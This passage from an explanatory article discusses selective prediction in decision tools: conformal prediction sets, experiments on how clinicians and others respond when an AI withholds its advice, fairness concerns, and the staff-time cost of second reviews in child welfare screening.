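The last column shows the selective policy's drawback, which is that it led to more misses. About a third of the defendants broke their release terms, so for every 100 defendants the policy led to about 10 fewer false alarms than constant advice but 3 more misses. It is the better choice only if a miss is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. With the 30 percent cut-off, an agency that considers a miss nine times as bad would have done better to show every score, though a lower cut-off could change that.

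This policy withholds a prediction when the person's own estimate is probably at least as good, whether or not the prediction is mid-range. In Douglas County, if a child's score were 8, a team that had guessed 8 might see nothing, while a team that had guessed 14 would see the score. This seems better than hiding all mid-range scores, though it requires teams to record a guess for every child.

### Listing the outcomes the tool can't rule out

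Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list, called a prediction set, that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose developers want a 90 percent rate for a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays:

1. They take 99 past X-rays that the model wasn't trained on and whose correct diagnosis they know.
2. For each one, they subtract the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. A large value means that the model was badly wrong.
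3. They sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new patient, they list every diagnosis whose probability is at least 1 − 0.8, or 20 percent.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new patient's value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the correct diagnosis is on the list. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model produces longer lists.

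A prediction set is useful when there are many possible outcomes, because a doctor considering eight diagnoses learns a lot from a list of two. With only two possible outcomes, it can be useless. A patient with a 95 percent chance of arthritis gets a list with one entry. A patient with a 60 percent chance gets both "arthritis" and "no arthritis", since 60 and 40 percent are both above the 20 percent cutoff. That list rules nothing out and doesn't show that arthritis is more likely. For an uncertain case with two outcomes, giving a prediction set is therefore equivalent to abstaining with a known error rate.

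Rare events cause a further problem because the guarantee is an average over everyone. With a base rate of 2 percent, as in the unnamed Colorado county's trial, a tool that listed only "no placement" for every child would be right 98 percent of the time. It would satisfy a 90 percent guarantee while missing every child who entered care.

Developers can fix this by setting separate cut-offs for the two outcomes, so that the list includes the actual outcome for 90 percent of the children who enter care and 90 percent of those who don't. Suppose this means listing "placement" whenever the predicted chance of placement is at least 3 percent and "no placement" whenever it is at most 15 percent. A child with a 7 percent chance would get both. A child with a 20 percent chance would get only "placement", although four out of five such children stay at home, so caseworkers would be better off with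 the percentages.

### How people interpret a missing prediction

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found that when a tool withholds a prediction, people don't decide quite as they would if the tool didn't exist. Developers often assume they do when testing abstaining tools in simulations. The researchers asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients with severe trouble breathing, who were described in writing. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and an AI gave a score for each condition. Clinicians treated three patients alone and then six with the AI.

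The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold all of the AI's wrong predictions, along with a few right ones to make the test more realistic. Half of the clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld prediction, while the other half saw every prediction. The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was selected for withholding.

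| | Correct treatment decisions | Untreated among those who needed treatment | Treated among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed as many patients who needed treatment as they did when shown the wrong predictions. They seem to have read the message about the withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. They had all first ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so a warning in the instructions wasn't enough.

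Another possible explanation is that the AI still showed scores for the patient's other conditions, and those came to mind more easily. A tool that makes only one prediction would not have this problem. But an earlier experiment with wildlife conservation data, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), also provides evidence that the message matters. People's accuracy depended on whether they saw the AI's prediction and whether they knew that the AI had deferred to them.

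Practice with decision-support tools may help. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, withholding predictions raised the rate of missed treatment by 2 percentage points, compared with 13 among the others. But Jabbour and colleagues didn't design the study to compare these groups, and the clinicians who had used the tools were also older and more often physicians.

In child welfare, a team that saw no score might assume that the family's records contained nothing worrying and lean towards screening out. An agency could prevent this by telling staff exactly when the tool withholds a score. But if staff know that it does so whenever the chance is between 5 and 15 percent, they can infer that range from a blank screen, so the agency might as well show it. No field study appears to have tested a tool that withholds mid-range scores from caseworkers.

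### Who loses the score

Withholding scores could also deprive staff of help when they need it most. In the unnamed Colorado county, nearly all of the tool's benefit came from complex reports, and supervisors in Allegheny County said they used the score when they were unsure. If reports like these often receive mid-range scores, withholding those scores would leave staff with less evidence in difficult cases.

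The effect may depend on how staff see their own abilities. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI. For half of them, the AI withheld its advice on two of decisions three to six, chosen at random. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

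Among the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skills most highly, acceptance rose from 38.2 to 53.3 percent if the AI had sometimes abstained. Among the rest it fell from 73.4 to 68.1 percent, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant (p = 0.016). Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing their judgement with the AI's, and that an occasional break makes them more receptive. If caseworkers are similar, experienced staff who dismiss the tool might accept its predictions more often if it sometimes abstained, while new staff would gain nothing. But the participants were members of the public making financial decisions, and those who switched had often started with an equally good option.

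Withholding scores can also disadvantage some families more than others. A model has little data on a family that has just moved to the state, so its estimate will tend to be close to the average. If the average is in the withheld range, caseworkers will see no score for these families more often, and the families may face more second reviews.

A model that is inaccurate for one group can also put the wrong people in the middle band. Murphy and colleagues found that PREVENT tended to overestimate risk for Chinese Americans. In one risk band, about a fifth as many people had a heart attack or stroke as the model predicted, though the whole group had only 25 such events. Doctors may therefore be sending some low-risk Chinese American patients for calcium scans they don't need.

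Selective advice doesn't necessarily make decisions fairer either. Noti and Chen calculated how much more harshly workers' errors fell on black defendants than on white ones. Their index was 0.094 without advice, 0.145 with selective advice and 0.152 with constant advice. Before withholding any scores, an agency could use old cases to check, for each group, how often it would withhold scores and how many mistakes staff make with and without them.

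### What a second review costs

Many of these problems would matter less if a second team looked more closely at every report whose score was withheld, but that takes time. At twelve minutes and at least three people per discussion, 100 reports took Douglas County about 60 hours of staff time. If 40 of those reports fell into the middle band and each got a second discussion of the same length, the county would need about 24 more hours of staff time. Other families would wait longer, or staff would spend less time on each.

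An agency could reduce the extra time by reviewing a report again only if the score is near the threshold and the first team is still unsure. If teams were unsure about half of the reports in the band, it would fall to 12 hours. Similarly, the heart guideline doesn't call for a calcium scan for a patient in the middle band if the doctor and patient have already settled on a treatment.
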